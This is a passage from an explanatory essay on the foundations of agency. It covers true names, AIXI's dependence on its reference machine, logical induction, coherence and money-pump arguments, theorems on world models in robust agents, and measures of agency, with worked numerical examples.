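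Some later logicians disagree. Saul Kripke argued that a computation is a kind of deduction. If first-order logic can express every step of a mathematical argument, then Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of the computation's result, and Turing had shown that a machine can find any such proof. The thesis then follows. But the premise about first-order logic is itself a claim about informal mathematics, and Turing might have said that it also rests on intuition. A proof like this is useful because it replaces one informal step with another that is easier to inspect.

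Turing's thesis is also narrower than many people think, because it covers only what a person can compute with pencil and paper. Suppose a machine spent a minute on its first step and half as long on each later step as on the one before. It would finish infinitely many steps within two minutes, and could work out whether any given computer program ever stops. No Turing machine can do that, but the thesis would still stand because the machine is outside its scope. A definition of agency should be equally clear about which agents it covers, so that readers can tell whether bacteria and companies are counterexamples.

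Someone checking the definitions should look for both agreement between different definitions and a direct analysis of what agents do. Agreement is weaker evidence when the definitions have a common origin. If two theorists both start from expected utility, it isn't very surprising that they classify the same systems as agents.

### True names

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth calls a formal definition the "True Name" of a concept if it keeps working as intended even under a lot of optimisation. He imagines engineers who worry that a secure device will leak secrets by radio. They design it so that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, but a clever adversary uses more complicated statistics to recover some of the information. If they had ensured zero mutual information instead, the adversary could have learned nothing from the leaked signal.

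A small example shows how these two quantities can differ. Suppose the secret X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks Y, which is X squared. Two quantities have zero correlation if the average of their product equals the product of their averages. X has an average of 0, and so does the product of X and Y, because it is X cubed, which equals X for all three values. The correlation is therefore zero. But an adversary who sees that Y is 0 knows that X is 0, and if Y is 1 she knows that X is −1 or 1. Her best guess is right two times in three, compared with one time in three without Y.

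Mutual information measures, in bits, how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. X has three equally likely values, so its uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Learning Y leaves the adversary with no uncertainty one-third of the time and with one bit two-thirds of the time, because X could still be −1 or 1. That averages about 0.67 bits, so Y carries about 0.92 bits of information about X. Mutual information is zero only if learning Y never changes the probability of any value of X, in which case an adversary has nothing to exploit.

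Zero correlation failed Carnap's criterion of similarity. The engineers wanted the adversary to be unable to learn anything, but zero correlation only means that she can't learn anything in one particular way. Exactness wasn't the problem, because zero correlation is just as exact as zero mutual information.

One commenter under Wentworth's post pointed out that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample. For example, two unconnected coins might both land heads, heads, tails. The mutual information calculated from those three pairs of tosses would be 0.92 bits, though the true figure is zero. This is a problem with measuring mutual information, not with its definition, and engineers who know how a device works needn't rely on samples alone.

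A good definition can also mislead people who apply it carelessly. Suppose the secret is a single bit, the device's electricity use is a random bit, and the radio signal is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they don't. Neither the signal nor the electricity use reveals anything about the secret on its own, but together they reveal it. Mutual information is still the right concept, and the engineers need to calculate it between the secret and everything the adversary can observe, taken together.

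Wentworth's "acid test" for a true name is to prove, mathematically and empirically, that systems which fit the definition also have the other properties people expect. He gave force as an example in the comments. We can measure force by how far it stretches a spring, but we trust the concept beyond springs mainly because it has a very reliable relationship with mass and acceleration.

We can apply this idea to definitions of goals and beliefs. If a theory implies that Levine's drone wants to deliver a pizza to a customer and believes the highway is her address, then correcting the drone's map should normally make it fly to her house. If it still flies to the highway, the theory is probably wrong about the goal or the belief, and one of its definitions may be wrong.

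One commenter argued that robustness to optimisation is a consequence of finding a true name, not what makes it one. Similarly, "robust to people trying to push it" describes an effect of inertia but isn't a good definition of it. Wentworth basically agreed, though he thought robustness might be a sufficient condition. A definition that survives all optimisation may well be right, but its survival doesn't explain why it is right or help anyone to find it. It is also hard to know whether a definition would survive. For example, zero correlation looks fine until somebody tries the right statistics. The acid test is therefore more useful in practice, since people can check the expected properties one at a time.

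### Wyeth's standards

Wyeth has proposed three standards for whether a theory of intelligence will be useful in practice. The first is that its definitions should be robust, meaning that arbitrary choices in the mathematics shouldn't matter much. Turing machines are very robust, because one can change the number of symbols or let the tape extend in both directions without changing which functions they can compute. Wyeth also wants a theory to remain useful when its assumptions are slightly wrong. Linear algebra is useful partly because many curves are nearly straight over short distances.

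His second standard is that an agent should be able, at least in principle, to learn whatever the theory leaves unspecified by interacting with the world. For example, Bayesian probability theory doesn't specify starting probabilities, but people who start with different ones tend to converge as they see the same evidence. Learning can therefore make up for some arbitrariness in the definitions.

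The third standard is that the theory should have a continuous relaxation, a version that one can improve through many small adjustments. Engineers train neural networks this way. Wyeth admits that this standard may be more controversial than the others and that he isn't sure why it should hold at a fundamental level. It seems sensible for a constructive theory, but less so for a theory that is only supposed to explain what agents are. For example, Turing defined computation entirely in discrete steps, and that doesn't make his definition worse.

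### AIXI and its reference machine

AIXI weights possible worlds by program length, which depends on its reference machine. This dependence does limited harm to pure prediction. A universal machine can imitate any other machine, so it can run another machine's programs by adding a translator of fixed length. Switching between universal machines therefore changes program lengths by at most a constant. Solomonoff's predictor, which uses the same kind of weighting, makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence without randomness, and switching machines changes that limit by at most a constant. The constant can be large, but the limit stays finite, so the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

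*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that there can be no similar result about AIXI. Its main construction takes any computable rule of behaviour, such as doing nothing, and defines a world that behaves just like AIXI's usual mixture of possible worlds as long as the agent follows the rule. If the agent ever breaks the rule, it goes to "hell", where it gets no reward for the rest of time.

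We can choose a machine that makes this world 100 times as probable as the usual mixture. AIXI then assigns a probability of about 99 per cent to the hypothesis that breaking the rule would send it to hell. Breaking the rule therefore has an expected value of less than 0.01, on a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, and AIXI follows the rule as long as it expects to get more than 0.01 by doing so. Even if some other action would earn the maximum reward forever, AIXI never discovers its mistake, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until it breaks the rule.

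For example, suppose the task is to predict a string of bits and the rule gets only every third bit right. AIXI can get stuck at one third correct, while random guessing would get about half right.

This also undermines the claims that AIXI is optimal. Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average reward across all computable environments, weighted in the same way as AIXI's hypotheses. But Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI built on one machine can score almost as badly as possible by another machine's weights, and that an agent that does nothing can score almost as well as possible with the right choice of machine. Hibbard mentioned another guarantee, that no agent can beat AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another. This also holds for every other way of behaving, because for each one there are environments that reward it and punish the alternatives.

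These machines are contrived, as Leike and Hutter acknowledge, and a natural one might work well, but nobody has managed to say what makes a machine natural. One attempt looked for a stable pattern in how easily machines simulate one another, but no such pattern exists. One could instead require the machine to have short translators to and from some reference machine, but then somebody has to choose the reference machine. It also isn't clear that this requirement would exclude enough bad machines. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, the bad machine in the example above needs only about seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, and the translator in the other direction can be short too if the rule is simple.

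Their results apply to many Bayesian agents besides AIXI, because these agents don't explore enough to correct a bad starting point. Adding exploration helps. One method in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* is Thompson sampling, where the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. But exploration can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter note that one exploring agent has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful.

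Hutter called AIXI complete once someone has fixed the reference machine, among other things, but that choice leaves a lot open. AIXI's equation is short and exact, but the theory fails Wyeth's first standard, and the failure affects its definition of intelligence. Some versions of AIXI behave stupidly, so being AIXI can't be what makes an agent intelligent. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", which depends on the choice of machine.

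### One criterion that implies many properties

Logical induction is a more encouraging case. It concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that one hasn't had time to work out, such as the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help much here, because it requires a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the claim about π is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be equally sure of both.

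Because it wasn't clear what would count as a solution, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, collected 17 properties that they or earlier writers had wanted from a good reasoner with limited time. For example, if a reasoner has no efficient way to predict the distant digits of π, she should give each one about a 10 per cent chance of being a 7. If she knows that two claims can't both be true, the probabilities she gives them shouldn't add up to more than 1, even before she can prove either. Claims she calls 30 per cent likely should be true about 30 per cent of the time. She should expect her future beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than her present ones.

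The definition of a logical inductor treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays a dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner who thinks a claim is 50 per cent likely will buy or sell its share for 50 cents. Roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader who uses an efficient strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from her over time.

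Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents for later and later digits of π. A trader can sell the reasoner a share each time for 50 cents and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average profit of 40 cents per share. If this went on forever, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually stop making this mistake.

The idea comes from an older argument that a rational person's beliefs shouldn't let a bookmaker make a guaranteed profit from her. That standard is far too demanding for anyone with limited time, because a bookmaker can beat her by knowing a mathematical fact that she doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only traders whose strategies a computer can work out reasonably quickly. They give an algorithm that meets the criterion. Roughly, it combines more and more traders into one large trader and sets each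 day's prices so that this trader has almost nothing to gain.

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm so that a computer could run it and traders couldn't exploit it in this way. Those are two of the 17 properties, and the team then proved that it has ten more. This is very good evidence of fruitfulness, and it is the mathematical half of Wentworth's acid test. Several of the properties had been in the literature for decades, and the list includes some that the algorithm lacks, so it is less likely that the team, who compiled the list themselves, chose properties that suited their answer.

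Informally, we expect a good reasoner who sees more and more examples of a general claim to approach certainty that it is always true. No computable method can do this if its beliefs also become logically consistent in the limit. The informal concept of good reasoning therefore includes requirements that can't all be met, so an exact definition shouldn't be faulted for leaving something out.

Its other shortcomings matter more. The algorithm is far too inefficient to use, and it doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about. Most of its good properties hold only in the long run, with poor guarantees about how soon. A reasoner could quote absurd prices for a million days and still be a logical inductor if she did well enough afterwards, so meeting the criterion doesn't show that she is any good today. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that the criterion captures "a portion" of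 good reasoning about logical facts.

It is also unclear whether logical inductors give sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true. Mathematicians can often reason this way, for instance about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. An agent that knows its own program may need to do so whenever it makes a choice. The agent with the two banknotes took the five because it couldn't reason sensibly about what would happen if it took the ten.

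## Checking what the theorems say about real systems

Four questions help to show whether a theorem about agents applies to real ones, and whether its conclusion is as strong as it sounds.

1. What does the theorem assume? Some assumptions appear only in the definitions.
2. Which real systems meet those assumptions, and has anyone checked?
3. Does the conclusion concern something inside the system, or is it only a way of describing what the system does?
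4. What follows if an assumption is only roughly true?

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem people most often cite as a reason to treat agents as expected utility maximisers. It assumes four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities.

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
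- **Transitivity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided the rest of the gamble is the same.

If an agent's preferences obey all four, one can give each outcome a utility so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. To set the utility of any other outcome, one compares it with a gamble between the best and the worst. The utility is the chance of getting the best at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the outcome. In the first version of the umbrella example, being dry but encumbered was worth 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, so the walker would be indifferent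 between that and an even chance of the best and worst outcomes.

This is a representation theorem, which shows that anything obeying certain axioms can be described as if it had a certain structure. The utilities summarise the agent's preferences, but the agent needn't store them or calculate with them. Real people also break the axioms. For example, the 17 people who made both of Allais's choices violated independence. The theorem implies nothing about an agent that obeys the axioms only most of the time.

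### Money pumps and incomplete preferences

People who expect powerful AI systems to obey the axioms usually argue that a system which broke them would lose out. Suppose a customer prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. She starts with a cup of tea. A trader sells her cocoa, then coffee, then tea, each time for her current drink and a dollar. She has her tea back but has lost three dollars, and the trader can start again.

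In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson sets a higher standard. The argument must show that an otherwise rational agent would, in some possible situation, pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what choices she would face. A customer who knew about all three offers in advance might refuse the first, so a good pump needs a more careful sequence of offers. The simple pump also works only against cyclic preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, but has no preference between tea and cocoa, violates transitivity without having cyclic preferences, and the trader can't count on her to give up tea for cocoa.

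In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues that no theorem shows that an agent is liable to choose a strategy worse than another available one unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. He says people in AI safety have claimed for about fifteen years that such theorems exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't one, because it takes its axioms as given and implies nothing about losing money. Money pumps are separate arguments for accepting those axioms, and Thornley thinks they fail to justify the completeness axiom.

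Suppose a collector can't rank a painting and a violin. She isn't indifferent between them, because then she would prefer the painting plus 100 dollars to the violin, and she doesn't. She owns the painting and has 100 dollars. A dealer offers her the violin for both, and she agrees, since she doesn't prefer what she has. The dealer then offers the painting for the violin, and she agrees for the same reason, which leaves her with the painting but without the 100 dollars.

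She can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She gave up the painting with 100 dollars, so she refuses the painting alone and keeps the violin. The rule doesn't force her to act against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the painting to the violin. Thornley argues that it protects her from every money pump that targets incompleteness. Yet no utility function represents her preferences, because if the painting and the violin had equal utility, she would prefer the painting with 100 dollars to the violin, and she doesn't.

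A drawback of the rule is that her choices now depend on her past. Another collector with the same tastes, who received the violin as a gift, could accept the swap that she refuses. This may explain why some philosophers disagree. Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, holds that agents with incomplete preferences are already vulnerable to money pumps. That is true of the collector if she judges each offer on its own.

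The theorems openly assume completeness, so anyone who argues that capable agents must maximise expected utility has to defend it separately. Some of Thornley's critics think he is only arguing about words, since the theorems do concern coherence and state this assumption, but their reply doesn't supply that defence. According to the blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and independence also assume complete preferences, so the case for those axioms would be weaker without completeness. The post adds that some proposals for getting AI systems to accept being shut down rely on designs that violate completeness. A better reply to Thornley is to ask for an example of a highly capable and useful system that has incomplete preferences and isn't obviously foolish.

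### Whether any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah raised a different objection in 2018, which applies even if an agent obeys every axiom. Any behaviour maximises some utility function. We can construct one by giving a utility of 1 to every possible history of the world in which the system always does what it would in fact do, and 0 to the rest. The customer with the tea then maximises utility by going round in circles and paying a dollar each time. Even a rock has a utility function in this sense, so knowing that an AI system has one doesn't help us predict what it will do.

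The usual answer is to specify the outcomes in advance. If they are drinks and dollars rather than whole histories, the customer does violate transitivity. Another is to require that the utility function be much simpler than a full record of the behaviour. Either restriction makes the claim substantial, but neither comes from the theorem. Whether an AI system cares about resources rather than, say, following a particular routine depends on the system. Anyone who argues from coherence to dangerous behaviour therefore needs to say which outcomes the system's preferences are about and why.

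### Markets that nobody can pump

In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth describes how markets made him doubt the coherence arguments. Extracting free money from a financial market is very hard, so if those arguments are right, a market should have a utility function. When he tried to work out what that function was, he came across an economic result called the non-existence of a representative agent. Even an ideal market that nobody can exploit needn't behave like a single expected utility maximiser, because the trades it accepts can depend on how it reached its present state.

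A market of two traders is enough to show this. Ann and Ben together own 160 Apple shares and 160 Google shares. Ann's utility is three times the logarithm of her Apple holding plus the logarithm of her Google holding. Ben's utility has the weights reversed, so he favours Google.

| | Ann's Apple | Ann's Google | Ben's Apple | Ben's Google | Value of one Apple share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 120 | 40 | 40 | 120 | 1 Google share |
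| Second case | 150 | 100 | 10 | 60 | 2 Google shares |

For small trades, Ann values an extra Apple share at three times her Google holding divided by her Apple holding, which is 3 × 40/120 = 1 Google share in the first case and 3 × 100/150 = 2 in the second. Ben values it at his Google holding divided by three times his Apple holding, which is 120/120 = 1 in the first case and 60/30 = 2 in the second. If an outsider offers one Apple share for one and a half Google shares, both traders would refuse in the first case and accept in the second. The two cases have the same total holdings and differ only in who became rich through earlier trades, so no utility function of the market's total holdings can produce both answers.

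Nobody can pump this market in either case. If an outsider could leave Ann and Ben with fewer shares in total without making either worse off, the two of them could have rearranged their shares the same way and kept the difference. Since they trade freely with each other, they would already have done so.

If the market's preferences are about who owns what, they are incomplete when each trader can veto a deal. Suppose one offer takes an Apple share from Ann and gives Ben three Google shares, while another gives Ann three Apple shares and takes a Google share from Ben. Ann blocks the first and Ben blocks the second, although accepting both would make each of them richer. Clever traders would notice this and agree to accept both. That is a good reason to expect very capable groups to behave more like a single agent, but it doesn't apply to systems whose parts can't make deals, such as the organs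 of a body.

Wentworth thinks that when real agents don't match the mathematics of ideal agency, that strongly suggests the mathematics is wrong. A defender of the norm could reply, as Savage did to Allais, that the market is making a mistake. But the example still matters for a descriptive theory, because it shows that a system can be hard to exploit without having a utility function, and many real systems may be like this.

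### Selection theorems and the good regulator

Wentworth's broader strategy is to ask what kinds of system emerge from selection processes such as evolution or neural network training. A selection theorem is a proof that systems which survive such a process, or do well on a range of tasks, must have a certain structure. Coherence arguments are similar attempts to show that competition favours agents with utility functions.

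Organisms and some trained networks seem to consist of modules, parts that interact much more within themselves than with one another, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of modularity. Wentworth expects a theorem built on the wrong definition to need very restrictive assumptions and to give only a weak conclusion, so he also treats those features as a warning sign.

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published an early theorem about control that proves much less than its title suggests. "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" suggests that anything that controls its surroundings must represent them. In the theorem, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible or, more formally, minimises its entropy.

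*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that Conant and Ashby's theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator gives a fixed response to each state instead of choosing at random. Conant and Ashby count that fixed pattern of responses as a model, but the pattern can be trivial. Suppose a room stays at 20 degrees in any weather as long as the heater is off. A regulator that always leaves the heater off is then optimal, and its "model" pairs every kind of weather with the same response. The theorem's standard of success, a predictable outcome, is also strange, because a heater that always brings the room to exactly 40 degrees meets it perfectly.

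### Robust agents and causal models

Richens and Everitt wanted a result that would show less ambiguously that an agent has learned something about its world. They represent the world as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of variables, arrows showing which variables directly influence which, and probabilities for each variable given its direct influences. The agent makes a single decision, and must make it well after interventions, in which someone forces a variable to take some value or changes it in some other fixed way, perhaps only with a certain probability. The agent knows which intervention has taken place but gets no chance to practise. Its regret is the expected utility of the best available policy minus that of its own policy.

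They prove that if an agent has zero regret under every mixture of these interventions, then for almost all such problems its decisions reveal the whole causal network behind its utility, including variables the agent can't see. If its regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow roughly in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing.

For example, suppose an agent wins a dollar for correctly guessing whether a lawn is wet, and the lawn is wet on 80 per cent of mornings. We tell the agent that someone has dried the lawn with probability q. The chance of a wet lawn is then (1 − q) × 0.8, so the agent should guess "wet" until q reaches 0.375, where the chance is one half. If we don't know how often the lawn is wet but see the agent's guess change at q = 0.375, we can calculate that the lawn is wet on 80 per cent of mornings.

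Next we tell the agent that someone has also turned off the sprinkler overnight, and its guess now changes when q is one sixth. The chance of a wet lawn without the sprinkler must be 0.6, because five sixths of 0.6 is one half. A record of past mornings might not give us that number. If the gardener usually turns the sprinkler off when it rains, the lawn may be wet on most mornings when the sprinkler is off. The agent's guesses therefore contain information about causes as well as correlations.

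Richens and Everitt tried their method on 1,000 randomly generated simulated problems, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They compared the recovered networks with the true ones at different levels of regret. These simulations test the method in the kind of world the theorem describes, but they don't test whether any real system meets the theorem's assumptions.

Those assumptions are demanding. The agent's decision must not change anything in the environment that affects its utility, which holds for guessing about a lawn but not for delivering a pizza. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this assumption, which they say mainly simplifies the proofs. The agent must also cope with every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, and this requirement is harder to drop. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have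 received some treatment and has to work out how it changes their risks. A good doctor can do this for many treatments but surely not for every conceivable change to the human body. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned part of the causal network, but this theorem doesn't show which part.

The converse also holds, so an accurate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. The competence the theorem assumes is therefore almost equivalent to the knowledge in its conclusion. The theorem is still useful because competence is easier to observe than knowledge, but applying it would require observing a great deal of competence.

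### General agents and their world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act repeatedly and change their surroundings. It varies the goal instead of the environment. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

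The environment has finitely many states and at least two possible actions, and the agent can always see the current state. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent doesn't choose at random.

By a world model, Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of all those probabilities. It is worth checking this, because *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for video generators and learned simulators, among other things. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate that satisfies

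|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error in the estimated probability of an outcome that happens half the time is at most about 0.075. At a depth of 10,001, this limit falls to 0.0075. But for an outcome with a probability of 0.01, the limit at a depth of 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the standard without knowing about some rare events.

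The proof gives a method for reading the estimates off the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70 per cent of the time, and we want to infer that figure from a robot's choices. We offer it an either-or goal: wave and then have the door open at most k times in ten presses, or beep and then have it open more than k times. We only need to see whether the robot waves or beeps. When k is 6, the chance of at most six openings is about 35 per cent, so the best choice is to beep. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven is about 62 per cent, so the best choice is to wave. From the switch at 7, we can infer that the probability is close to 0.7.

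A less reliable robot gives a less precise answer. If its failure rate can be as high as 0.4, it can choose either option when k is 7, because the less likely option still has more than 60 per cent of the other's chance, so it might switch at 7 or 8. Unlike the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, this theorem gives a definite result for an agent that is only roughly optimal.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. With a goal depth setting of 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the agents with the least experience and 0.066 for those with the most. Raising the setting to 600 reduced these errors to 0.155 and 0.031, so longer goals helped the least experienced agents much less.

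All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, and the method's success is encouraging. But the agents were built to learn a world model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can extract an existing model from an agent's choices alone, not that an agent trained without an explicit model would contain one.

### What the result leaves open

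Representation theorems can assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. Richens and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem because it recovers how the environment actually behaves. But it shows only that the agent's choices contain this information. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show whether the agent uses a world model for planning. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem, even if no part of the table resembled a model of the environment.

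The theorem doesn't apply to several kinds of agent. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent which cares only about the immediate effects of its next action needn't know the probabilities. For example, it can act optimally by knowing only which of two buttons is more likely to open a door, whether the chances are 20 and 10 per cent or 90 and 80. Agents with a single fixed goal are also excluded. We can't give E. coli an arbitrary sequence of goals, and Stockfish plays only to win. An AI system that follows instructions is a better candidate, but the guarantee no longer holds if the system always fails at even one goal that the proof needs.

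The assumptions don't fit the real world very well either. A dead bacterium can't return to an earlier state, and the theorem's agent stands outside its environment, as Alexei does. Emmy is too small to hold an accurate model of her whole world, so the theorem suggests that she can't be competent at every goal in it. Richens and colleagues similarly accept that an agent isn't guaranteed to succeed at long tasks in a domain if it can't feasibly learn how that domain works.

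*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. Agents may choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin to choose between the two parts of every either-or goal and reveal nothing. The paper also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. With the door, one could ask the robot to choose between a run of r failures and a run of s successes, and vary the lengths of the runs.

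His other extension covers agents that can't fully see the state of the world. Strangely, the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can achieve the goals in the proof by choosing its first action correctly and then moving at random, since it will eventually reach every state. It may not know when it has succeeded. It needs the hidden probabilities only because the goals refer to hidden states.

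Cifuentes points out that an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world if its goals referred only to what it observes. The proof also assumes that the agent has unlimited time. He warns that the result might be false if slow success counted for less, as it does for a bacterium looking for food or a robot running on a battery.

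## Measuring how far a system is an agent

Nobody can check a new measure of agency against the true amount of agency in a system, because there is no other way to find that amount. If a measure gives a thermostat a high score, either thermostats are more like agents than most people think or the measure is bad. Deciding which requires a theory of agency, but people want the measure partly to test such theories.

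### How thermometry escaped the same circle

*Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describes how people who studied heat dealt with this same problem. A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced marks is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. Checking that requires comparing mercury's volume with its temperature at many points, which takes an accurate thermometer. The choice of liquid matters a lot. If a mercury thermometer and a water thermometer both have evenly spaced marks and agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, the water thermometer reads only about 26 degrees when the mercury one reads 50.

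The early investigators started from what they could feel, which was enough to show that boiling water is hotter than ice. They then looked for fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Even boiling wasn't as fixed as they hoped, because water without dissolved air can get well above 100 degrees in a clean glass vessel before it boils. The temperature of the steam above the water turned out to be much steadier, so they used that instead.

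In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare thermometers without assuming anything about how fluids expand. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, since a thing can't have two temperatures at once. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed much better, even when filled with air of different densities, so he preferred them. If two thermometers disagree, at least one must be wrong, but passing this test of comparability doesn't prove that a thermometer is right.

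Later, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) defined temperature using the new theory of thermodynamics, and physicists used his definition to correct the gas thermometers that had helped them develop the theory. Chang calls this epistemic iteration. At each stage, people accept an imperfect standard, use it to learn something, and then use what they learned to correct it.

In *The Plan*, Wentworth hopes for something similar in the study of agency, a "thermometer of abstraction" that could find high-level things such as trees or agents in any system and report them in a standard format. He compares it to introducing the thermometer to the study of thermodynamics. But thermometers came long before thermodynamics, and the early ones were crude. Wentworth doubts that optimising AI systems against rough measures of alignment will get anyone much closer to safe AI, just as improving a glider's range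 won't get it to the Moon. Chang's history suggests that a rough measure can still be useful if its users expect to correct it.

Thermometry had an advantage, because everyone agreed about many of the easy cases. For agency, most people would agree that a person is an agent and a rock isn't, but they agree much less about anything in between.

### What the numbers could mean

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished several kinds of measurement scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order. For example, geologists' hardness scale ranks minerals by which ones can scratch others. On an interval scale, equal differences also mean the same thing everywhere, but zero is arbitrary. Celsius is an interval scale, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length or temperature in kelvin, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. The utilities in the umbrella example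 form an interval scale.

An ordinal measure of agency would be enough to support Levine's idea that a thermostat, a chess engine and a human belong on one scale, but claiming that one system is twice as much of an agent as another requires a ratio scale.

The measurement also needs construct validity, meaning that it should track the concept it is named after. A bathroom scale gives consistent readings, but it doesn't measure intelligence. A valid measure of agency should roughly agree with other plausible measures of agency, differ from measures of other things, such as skill, and help predict behaviour that wasn't used to calculate it.

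### Which description predicts better

Several proposed measures of agency start from what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The main alternative here is the physical stance, which means predicting from physical laws and what the thing is made of. The intentional stance works better for a chess computer, but the physical stance works better for a falling stone, because supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. Dennett thinks we are justified in treating something as an agent when this helps us predict it.

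Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation.

1. List possible "devices", which are rules that go directly from what the system has sensed and done to what it does next.
2. List possible agents, each with a goal. Work out the best actions for that goal and allow for some mistakes.
3. Give devices and agents equal odds, calculate how probable each group made the observed behaviour, and update the odds using Bayes' rule.

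The method was tested on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depended only on its last move and what was in front of it. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, and so about 280 trillion possible rules. An agent wanted to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypotheses made its path about 940 times as probable as the device hypotheses did. The agent hypotheses also made the path more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum of 36. When the triangle ran in circles or turned at each wall, the device hypotheses made its path much more probable.

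The result can depend heavily on which agents are on the list. In one test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. When agents had to keep the same goal throughout, this path was about a trillion times as probable under the device hypotheses as under the agent hypotheses. When agents could switch goals, the path was more probable under the agent hypotheses, by an even larger factor. The method also has no category for things that are neither agents nor devices. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the calculation gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device, though neither description predicted its movement well.

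Orseau and colleagues also consider listing every computable device, weighted by program length as in AIXI. Some of those programs contain a planner and a goal, so every agent also appears on the list of devices, with a program longer by the fixed amount needed to specify the planner. The odds in favour of agency therefore can't rise above a certain limit, however long one watches. The limit depends on the reference machine, which brings back the problem of choosing one. Penalising slow programs makes this problem much less severe but introduces another arbitrary choice.

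### Whether the system would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is very good at stopping water, but it isn't trying to. It isn't an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

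In their example, a mouse on a patch of ice can head left or right. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Heading right gets it the cheese 70 per cent of the time, and heading left 30 per cent. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four, heading left gets it the cheese 70 per cent of the time. The mouse passes the test if it starts heading left after having a chance to learn about the change.

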